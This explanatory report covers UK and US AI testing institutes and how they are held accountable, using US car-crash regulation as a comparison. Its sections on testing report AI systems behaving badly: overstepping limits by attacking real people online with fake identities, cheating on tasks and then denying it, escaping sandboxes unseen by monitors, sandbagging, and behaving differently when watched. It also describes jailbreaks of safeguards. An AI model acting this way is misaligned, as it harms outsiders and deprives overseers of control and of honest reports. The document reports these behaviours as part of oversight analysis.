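# Public AI Safety Institutes and Regulators: Their Authority and Accountability

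## What public AI safety bodies do and who answers for them

Public AI safety bodies are government organisations that test advanced AI models, study their risks or supervise the companies that build them. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build most of these models and control who may examine them before release, so public bodies need access to models they do not own. Some of these bodies work by agreement with the companies, and others have legal powers. In this report, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a developer is the company that builds a model.

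### Why governments wanted their own testers

Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do, because they have the training data, the internal test results and the earlier versions that were never released. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) reported that most evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) took place inside the leading companies, with no common standard of quality. Neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. Until late 2023, companies normally briefed officials on the risks of their models (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024), and these briefings covered what the companies chose to measure and mention.

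Governments also hold knowledge that developers lack. To judge whether a model would help someone make a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult and which information is dangerous, and states keep much of that secret. For this reason, the UK government argued that only governments can run tests on national security matters. This argument is probably harder to answer than the one about independence, because a private laboratory could in principle be independent of developers' commercial interests but could not easily supply classified knowledge.

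Both arguments stemmed from a worry about being unprepared. The British institute's stated mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances, and ministers expected to write better rules once they understood the technology better.

### From Bletchley to an international network

The UK started with a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Companies at the summit committed to independent testing of their latest models. The institute has been called the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 2025. The US announced its own institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in November 2023. Japan followed in February 2024.

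*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups these three together because each is a technical body inside government, with a mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their funding and staffing differed widely. The UK institute began with £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the US institute had $10 million and around a dozen staff.

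At the next summit, on 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU endorsed such institutes in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) and said they wanted a network to link them. The network began work that November with ten members, including Kenya, which had not signed the statement, but not Germany or Italy, which had. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to evolving priorities. In 2026 the network completed its first best-practice guide for outside evaluators, which AISI describes in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, which developers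 are free to ignore, covers topics such as choosing the right benchmark and making results comparable between testers.

### Five roles

The term "AI safety bodies" can obscure differences in what these organisations can do, so this section distinguishes five roles.

- A technical institute tests models and researches their risks, usually without power to make or enforce rules. AISI is the standard example. Its founders wrote that it was not a regulator, that it would not designate any system as safe, and that it would hold no responsibility for release decisions.
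- A regulator applies binding law. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many kinds of task and go into many products), can request information from them and impose sanctions, as *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out.
- A standards body writes the technical methods and specifications that other people use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a framework for managing AI risks, and Japan modelled its own guidelines on it, according to Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*.
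- A private auditor or certifier checks a product or a company against a standard, normally for a fee. TÜV SÜD, a German company, does this for medical devices under EU law.
- A developer builds the model, tests it first and, unless some law intervenes, decides when to release it. OpenAI is one.

Real organisations combine these roles, so their names are a poor guide to their powers. The American institute sits inside NIST, a standards body. The AI Office has a safety unit that does work much like AISI's. *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* (Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises an expert workshop where participants suggested that institutes could evaluate models, develop standards and coordinate private testers all at once.

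### Delegation and accountability

Delegation means giving another body a task or a power to carry out on one's behalf. Political scientists call the giver the principal and the other body the agent. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes parliamentary government as a chain of such relations, in which voters delegate to representatives, representatives to a cabinet of ministers, and ministers to civil servants or to more or less independent agencies.

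Checking is the weak point of every link. People delegate work because they lack the time or skill to do it, and the same lack makes it hard for them to judge how well it was done. Suppose a minister asks an institute whether a new model could carry out a serious cyberattack. The minister cannot rerun the tests and has to rely on the institute's report, but a reassuring report could result from a harmless model, a badly designed test, or testers who gave up too early. Repeating the whole exercise would settle the matter but would roughly double the work. The institute has a similar difficulty with the developer, since it may see only as much of the model as the developer allows. When something goes wrong, outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what, because many people had a part in the decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands.

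Accountability runs back up the chain of delegation. Bovens defines it as a relation in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or even a journalist. The consequences can be a fine, a forced resignation or the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. They only have to be possible, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. An audit office that exposes waste, for example, usually relies on parliament to press the minister, who then presses the agency. The forum also does not have to be the body that delegated the task, so a court can review an agency's decision without having given the agency its job.

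This definition is deliberately narrow. In ordinary political talk, "accountable" is a word of praise, close to "responsible" or "well run". In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguished accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. The second sense is the useful one for comparing institutions, because anyone can check whether a forum has the right to demand an explanation.

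Transparency and consultation both differ from accountability, which requires a body to defend its actions after it has taken them. An institute that publishes every test report is transparent, and the reports may help a forum do its work, but publishing them doesn't oblige anyone to read them or give readers a right to an answer. A body that invites comments on its draft rules is consulting, because it takes advice before it acts.

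Independence means freedom from someone else's direction, and a body can have it and still be accountable, although people often treat the two as opposites. A regulator that takes no orders from ministers may still have to defend its decisions in court. A testing team inside a ministry has little independence but is accountable to its minister, who can question it at any time. It also matters whom a body is independent of, since one that is free from political direction may still depend heavily on the companies it tests.

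### Five questions, tried out on car crashes

Five questions bring out how any such body works:

1. Where does its authority come from: a statute, a minister's decision, or an agreement with the companies?
2. How does it get access to the thing it tests?
3. Who writes the yardstick, meaning the standard against which it judges the result?
4. What follows a bad finding?
5. Who can question the body itself?

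US car safety is a good case to try these questions on, because most of the answers are settled and public. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, runs two kinds of crash test. Compliance tests check whether a car meets the legal minimum. The others produce the 5-Star Safety Ratings, which NHTSA says give car buyers information about protection beyond what the law requires.

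NHTSA's authority comes from statute. After road deaths rose in the 1950s and 1960s, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and another law gave the agency its present form in 1970. *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces this history. The President appoints the head of the agency with the Senate's consent, and carmakers' agreement is not required.

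NHTSA gets access to vehicles for compliance testing by buying them from ordinary dealerships through competitive bids, according to *OVSC Mission*, a description of its compliance office. This prevents manufacturers from sending in specially prepared cars, but it also means that testing happens only after vehicles are on sale. The agency's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) explains that manufacturers certify their own vehicles and that NHTSA approves nothing in advance.

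AI differs most from cars here. A government can pay for a subscription to a released model like any other customer, but a subscription does not let its testers look inside the model or do pre-deployment testing (testing by outsiders before public release). Both require the developer's consent or a law that compels access. AISI began by relying on consent. Leading companies had pledged "priority access" to the taskforce that preceded it, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. Testers who need a company's goodwill have a reason to keep that company happy, which, Iyer notes, raises fears of regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees.

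Car safety testing is also an example of delegated work that is hard to check. Private laboratories run NHTSA's compliance tests under contract and send it reports. The inspector general's office at the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent department, audits the agency and found that its compliance office had no documented standard procedures or training for reviewing those reports.

NHTSA writes vehicle safety standards itself. It publishes each proposed standard, considers public comments (sometimes hundreds of thousands), and issues a final rule. The law requires each standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety, and use objective terms. NHTSA also publishes the scale for its star ratings. In the frontal test, a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour with two dummies in the front seats, and instruments measure the force on each dummy's body. NHTSA gives a seat five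 stars if the chance of serious injury is below 10% and one star if it exceeds 40%.

NHTSA sets its safety standards openly, but it is slow to issue them and they leave gaps. Congress ordered 22 new rules from the agency between 2012 and 2015. By 2022 NHTSA had issued six of them, all after their deadlines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in *Vehicle Safety* (2023) that crash-test dummies may poorly represent women, older people and heavier people. For instance, women have a greater risk of lower leg injuries in crashes than men, and the dummies may not reflect this. A car can therefore pass every test and still protect some passengers less well than the results suggest.

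When a car fails a compliance test, the manufacturer may inspect it, check how the laboratory calibrated its instruments and question the staff who ran the test. NHTSA's engineers then analyse the data, and if the evidence holds up, the agency can tell the company that it should recall the cars. If the company does not, the agency can make an initial decision of noncompliance, hold a public hearing and reach a final decision. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, sets the civil penalty at up to $27,874 for each violation, counts every vehicle as a separate violation, and caps the total for a related series at $139,356,994. A poor star rating does not trigger any such process. It is made public, and buyers decide whether to act on it. An AI institute without regulatory powers is closer to the star ratings in this respect, because it can inform people but has to rely on others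 to act.

Congress oversees NHTSA by holding hearings, setting deadlines and controlling its budget. GAO records that Congress also ordered the review of the dummies, in a 2021 infrastructure law. Under the motor vehicle safety chapter of the U.S. Code (2010), courts can review the agency's standards and interested members of the public can petition for new ones. But the Department of Transportation OIG found that NHTSA missed its 120-day response deadline for 87.5% of the petitions about safety standards that it received between March 2016 and December 2020. NHTSA accepted all six of the OIG's recommendations. The inspector general cannot enforce them, so if the agency is slow to act, it is up to the Secretary of Transportation or Congress to press it.

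## How the UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement

Unlike NHTSA, the UK AI Security Institute has no statutory basis. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and describes itself as a research organisation within government. Its staff can ask a developer for a model but cannot demand one, and they cannot delay or block a release.

No Act fixes the institute's place in government, so a Prime Minister can move it by announcement, as Andy Burnham did in July 2026. He divided DSIT's work among other departments and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Cabinet Office also took on responsibility for AI strategy and for spreading AI through the public sector. The institute is now closer to the centre of power, but it still shares a department with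 people whose job is to promote AI. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of DSIT a mistake and urged Burnham to demand more clarity about who was responsible for what.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, also needed no law to rename the institute in February 2025. In his written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better described what the staff had always worked on, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He wrote that their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. He added a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and kept within the institute's remit the risk that models themselves might become dangerous. AISI still works on a wider range of subjects than its name suggests, and has since published studies of whether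 chatbots misinform voters and how much AI raises productivity at work.

### One test, from agreement to release

AISI needs a developer's consent to test a model before release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give it early access under voluntary agreements, Paul Sandle of Reuters reported in August 2026. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told him that the institute could see almost every frontier model built by a Western company before its release. In its first year, AISI concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones in general ability. It can test an open-weight model without permission, since anyone can download it, but only after its release.

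Developers usually release a model with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous uses, but they often give AISI a non-public version and let it switch some of these filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it does this to measure the most that a model can do. This matters because a criminal who got around the filters would have access to the same abilities.

In other tests, AISI leaves the safeguards on and tries to break them. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

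How long AISI gets with a model depends on the developer, and it is sometimes too short. The Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) records a hearing on 8 July 2026 at which Charlie Maynard, an MP, raised two cases with Narayan. Maynard said AISI had only interim results from a "compressed testing window" for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and had been unable to verify that the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. Both could be right, since testers can fully test a model without seeing the exact version that the developer releases.

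The tests vary with the risk. To test hacking ability, AISI gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps alone, as an agent, on a simulated computer network called a cyber range. The agent may have to find a protected piece of data or carry out a whole attack. In spring 2026, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish.

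Scores like these can mislead in either direction. AISI has found that giving an agent more computing power changes its measured ability, so a failure may only mean that the testers stopped too early. An agent can also succeed by cheating. In 2026, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most would not admit it when asked. Testers therefore have to read the record of what an agent did as well as count its successes.

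AISI writes its own tests and does not grade the results as pass or fail. It also does not want its advice to be binding. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" but hoped to help establish good practice, which might later feed into formal technical standards.

AISI works through the findings with the developer, which can use them to strengthen its safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Narayan told the committee that the institute also shares what it learns with national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The public gets less information, some of it from AISI's website and some from the safety documents that developers publish with their models, so companies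 publish part of the public record of government tests.

AISI has become more willing to name models. By the time it had evaluated 22 models, it had published detailed evaluations of only two and kept the others anonymous in its figures, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. In 2026 it published separate findings on GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But in December it reported how often one recent model got past a monitor, using only the code name DERWENT and without identifying the developer.

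The developer may then fix the problem, postpone the release or go ahead anyway. When Maynard put it to Narayan that Britain could not stop a model's release, the minister replied, "We cannot stop those models."

### What a test cannot show if the model suspects one

After releasing an agent, a company relies partly on monitors to catch bad behaviour. A monitor is often a second AI model that reads what the agent does and the reasoning it writes down as it works. On 2 December 2026 the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which found that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

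In one experiment, AISI's researchers measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning gets little information if the model can do this much without writing it down.

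In another experiment, the researchers had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with 32% for DERWENT and less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which a model refused to try, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. AISI also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex operations.

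Models also sometimes behave differently when they are being watched. In one pre-deployment test, AISI found that in 96% of cases Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend.

That makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A model may leave a forbidden file alone because it learned in training to respect limits, or because it has inferred that someone is probably checking. The results look the same in both cases, and repeating the test would not distinguish them. Testers can make their simulations more realistic, but the models are good at spotting signs of a test. In April 2026 AISI put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its own research platform and took steps to hide the location from the agent. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed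 a timeline of some of the institute's research.

This problem affects tests of ability less, because a model that completes a difficult attack has shown that it can. A model that fails might be deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, so an AISI report that finds no dangerous abilities is weaker evidence than one that finds them.

### Should access be a legal duty?

On 13 July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group, called for a dedicated AI regulator. The regulator would have the power to compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when someone identified a harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group praised AISI's technical capacity but complained that AISI depended on voluntary cooperation and had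 no connection to regulatory action, which left a gap between finding a risk and preventing it.

That gap goes back to the institute's design. The UK government founded it to do research that would inform policy and supply technical tools for regulation, but Britain has never created a dedicated AI regulator to use those tools. Existing authorities cover areas such as competition and health and safety, and none is responsible for deciding whether a frontier model is fit for release. Ritchie writes in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI can advise a developer on how to reduce a serious risk, but has no power to respond if the developer declines.

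In July 2025, an MP asked whether the government would require AI models to be tested before release. The minister Feryal Clark answered that it would bring forward AI legislation, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. A year later there was still no such requirement, and eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) found no commitment to create one.

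Narayan gave his fullest defence of the voluntary system at the July hearing, five days before the Ada Lovelace Institute's report came out. He said that no country outside the US, to his knowledge, had a statute that gave it access to models before release, and that Britain was the only country besides the US with early access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Britain had achieved this by building a team worth working with, he said, so anyone who wanted to change the mechanism had to show that the replacement would work as well. He was "not at all ruling out" a law at some point. In his Reuters interview, published on 3 August, he said the government would look at regulation if circumstances changed and it seemed likely to help.

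Narayan's facts show that agreement can secure access to models, but not that the access will last. He called Britain's ability to see the models "very tenuous", and the committee's chair noted that the US had recently delayed British access to some of them. A company can shorten the testing period or withdraw altogether without breaking any law, and it would have most reason to do so when it expected a damaging result or was racing a competitor to market.

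The minister also argued that stopping models was hardly practical, because capable Chinese models were spreading openly and British law could not reach them. AISI's measurements give this some support. The institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Blocking a closed model would therefore delay a danger more than prevent it. Still, a delay of several months would help anyone who has to repair a hospital's or a bank's software. A regulator could also take steps short of a ban, such as requiring better safeguards before release.

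Giving AISI legal force might make companies less candid with it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* advises against making AISI a regulator, arguing that this would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. Companies voluntarily give AISI kinds of access that would be hard to specify in a statute. Developers give it insight into how they build their models, and it has attacked frontier companies' internal monitors to see where the monitors fail. A company facing a possible fine would probably have lawyers review every document before sharing it, and its engineers would be slower to mention a problem that nobody had asked about.

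This is a good argument for keeping AISI's researchers out of enforcement, but a weaker one against a law. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a dedicated regulator, which need not be AISI, and the Tony Blair Institute itself discussed a narrow bill on frontier AI safety that would leave details such as model access to later technical decisions. Separating testing from enforcement would not fully solve the problem, because developers would still be careful around testers who passed their findings to a regulator. But a law could guarantee a minimum, such as a fixed number of weeks with the final version of a model, and leave everything beyond that to agreement. Developers would also keep one of their present reasons to cooperate, because AISI has secret knowledge that lets it test for dangers they cannot test for themselves.

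Britain's limited leverage over the companies may be a harder problem than candour. As Narayan pointed out, none of them is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there. A British law could set conditions for selling a model in the UK, but a developer might respond by launching there late or not at all. By Narayan's account, no country has yet obtained early access by setting such conditions, so nobody knows how the companies would react.

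### The test that reached real people

The day after Narayan's interview appeared, AISI disclosed that one of its own tests had gone wrong. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff had noticed data leaving a testing system. The test compared two cyber ranges using 122 runs across seven models. AISI found that in ten of those runs an agent had gone beyond its task and acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. The staff counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

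In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press a real person to approve it. The person refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

General network monitoring raised the alert, and staff ended every run within an hour. The trouble had begun up to three days earlier, but nobody had noticed because AISI had no system built to watch the evaluation as it ran.

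Several of the causes were AISI's own choices. It had given the agents open internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests, and had switched off the developers' filters. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, did not reassess it quickly enough as models improved. The set-up does not explain all the misbehaviour, because in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

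AISI first told GitHub, the platform where much of the activity took place, then published its account a week after the discovery. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reported that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' powerful new tools. That seems unlikely in AISI's case, because much of its report is about the institute's own mistakes.

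AISI then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three promised changes and could resume most of its testing. It had tightened control of internet access, which staff must now justify each time. It had introduced a system that monitors tests as they run and can flag or block an action. It had also reassessed how it designs tests, assuming that a capable model may try to go beyond its task.

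The record of who checked this work is incomplete. The NCSC supported the changes, but it is also part of government and helped with the repairs. In August AISI said it intended to have METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, but the two were still settling its scope. On 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation of the models' behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5 had overstepped. Both investigators knew the subject well and had a stake in the outcome.

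AISI's team reran the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers concluded that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a test can do real damage.

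According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both investigations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. A minister who reads their reports has little hope of settling the question if a developer and a government institute can study the same behaviour and still disagree.

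### Who examines the examiner

AISI answers first to ministers, who can change its leadership, budget or remit. Narayan told the July hearing that Britain had built its understanding of frontier models "in the public sector with democratic accountability". That is true of the formal chain of accountability, but ministers are not neutral judges of the institute, because they present it as a British success and its access to models is their main argument against a new law. Independent expertise is also a problem. Before the move to the Cabinet Office, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so the person best placed to help the Prime Minister judge the institute's work was one of its leaders.

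Parliament can make ministers explain themselves in public. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026) records that when an MP suggested in May 2026 that voluntary commitments were not enough, Narayan pointed to rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots. Select committees, the cross-party groups of MPs that scrutinise government, can press harder because they ask follow-up questions. Maynard needed only a few to get the minister to admit that Britain cannot stop a release.

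The committees have questioned AISI itself less closely. On 4 September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. In her letter, House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether reporting requirements for such incidents were adequate and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She did not mention the incident at AISI, which the institute had disclosed a month earlier. The reorganisation may make such scrutiny harder, because select committees mostly shadow departments and the government has divided up the work of the department this committee shadowed.

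The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, could examine whether AISI uses its money well. It has a legal right to see departments' documents, a right that MPs on a committee usually lack. The National Audit Act 1983 bars it from questioning the merits of policy objectives, so it could examine whether the institute's tests are good value but not whether voluntary testing is the right policy. It would also need outside experts to judge the quality of the tests.

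Members of the public can request information from AISI under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which covers it because it is part of a government department. A request for the terms of an access agreement or the full results of a test would face the Act's exemptions for national security, commercial interests and information given in confidence. Someone whose request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal, but this can take far longer than the few months a frontier model stays at the frontier.

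Courts have little to review because AISI makes no binding decisions about models. A carmaker can challenge a final NHTSA decision because it has legal effects. A developer has no AISI order to appeal against, and neither does a member of the public who thinks the institute missed a danger.

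## The US testing center inside the Commerce Department

CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also tests models by agreement and has no statute of its own. It is a small unit of NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce. Since 2023 it has had three names and three directors, and the politicians above it have changed its instructions without needing a vote in Congress.

### Three names in three years

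President Biden created the US AI Safety Institute through an executive order in 2023, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. An executive order is a president's instruction to the federal government, and a later president can revoke it. Donald Trump did so when he returned to office in January 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and layoffs at NIST affected 73 staff.

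The institute continued after its founding order ended because the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, chose to keep it. In June 2025 he "re-established" it, in NIST's word, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its priorities. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows US innovation policy, reported that CAISI would be the industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research.

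The center's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, combines jobs that can conflict. Staff evaluate American models for national security risks, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. They examine foreign models for backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave. They also represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. Foreign regulators could use a finding that an American model is dangerous to argue for regulating it, so the staff who write up the finding have a reason to phrase it softly.

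The new name changed the work less than many people expected. CAISI went on testing models, published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and asked for comments on how to secure AI agents, although Axios had reported that it would probably turn from making AI safe to speeding it up.

The center's third name came from another executive order. In autumn 2026, Trump told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its writing, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). By mid-October, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The phrase normally means a system far more capable than any human, but federal documents now use it for ordinary AI as well. NIST's long-standing page on AI, for instance, is now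 titled *Super intelligence* (2017).

### A tester inside a measurement agency

NIST's main business is measurement. It calibrates instruments, keeps official time and sells reference materials, which are samples of known composition that laboratories use to check their equipment. It does not license products or fine anyone for selling bad ones. According to NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), its work on AI follows mandates from Congress, presidential orders and the expressed needs of industry and researchers. The standards it helps develop are voluntary.

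The Commerce Department is a sensible place for people who design tests. One recent test is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with CAISI under a research agreement. The answers could have both harmless and harmful uses. A method for synthesising a protein, for example, might help someone make a useful material or a dangerous one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that roughly 30 frontier models were generally right about half the time, and that the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but they found no such pattern.

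NIST's expertise helps in judging how reliable such a score is. If a model answers 67% of 600 questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of those that matter, its true rate is probably within about four percentage points of that figure. If experts picked the questions some other way, the margin is of little use for predicting how the model would do on different ones. In NIST AI 800-3, a report on evaluation statistics, NIST argues that evaluators should state the statistical model behind their analysis.

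Accuracy is also a poor measure of danger, since a correct answer may add nothing to what the user already knew or could easily look up. Researchers call the help a model adds "uplift" and can measure it by giving the same task to people with and without the model. On 24 November 2026 CAISI issued a draft guide to such studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Anyone can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

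Unlike NHTSA's final standards, CAISI's final documents are advice that companies can ignore. In October 2026, it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, in publishing ten practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks its operator's limits. AISI's test in July was such an incident. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity and notifying the government.

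DualChem also complicates the question of who writes the tests, because the government chose chemistry as the subject but Scale built the test and published the results. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, told FedScoop that the government had to analyse the results and make the policy decisions, and that Scale could easily build more such tests. He also said that the questions had to stay secret, because models learn to do well on tests that circulate widely. This secrecy means that outsiders largely have to trust that the test is good.

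No law gives CAISI a right to see a model, requires it to publish its findings, or protects its director from dismissal. Bills in Congress would establish a testing body in law. Until one passes, the secretary of commerce can expand, redirect, or close CAISI.

### What the companies agreed to

The institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda put in writing what two parties intend, and are usually hard to enforce in court.

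Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test the companies' models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as they do for AISI. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that the public had never seen.

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, so testers can use secret information without revealing it to the company. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, and a separate order gives the NSA the lead in classified ones.

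NIST's announcement does not mention any requirement for companies to submit every model, wait for the results or fix the problems testers find. It refers to "voluntary product improvements". It also does not mention any requirement for the government to test every model it receives or tell the public about a danger.

The announcement summarizes the agreements in a few paragraphs, and NIST did not publish their full text with it. Outsiders therefore cannot learn from it how long CAISI has access to a model, whether it sees the final version, whether the company may edit a report before publication, or how either side can withdraw. These terms determine how useful a test is. They also matter for accountability, because a congressional committee cannot tell whether a company has broken the terms or CAISI has failed to use them without knowing what they are.

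A bad result in a CAISI evaluation could still cost a developer money. CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluations of AI that the government is considering for USAi, its shared AI platform. An agency can decline to buy a model without any regulatory power. This gives CAISI some indirect influence over companies that want federal customers, but it does not prevent anyone else from getting a dangerous model.

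### Two directors gone and fewer reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became CAISI's director, but he held the post for only four days. The administration was in conflict with Anthropic at the time, and the Washington Post's sources said that his past job there was the reason for his departure, according to 张's *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数*. Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, replaced him and was in charge when CAISI announced the May agreements.

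The next month, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal, which attributed this to several people familiar with the matter.

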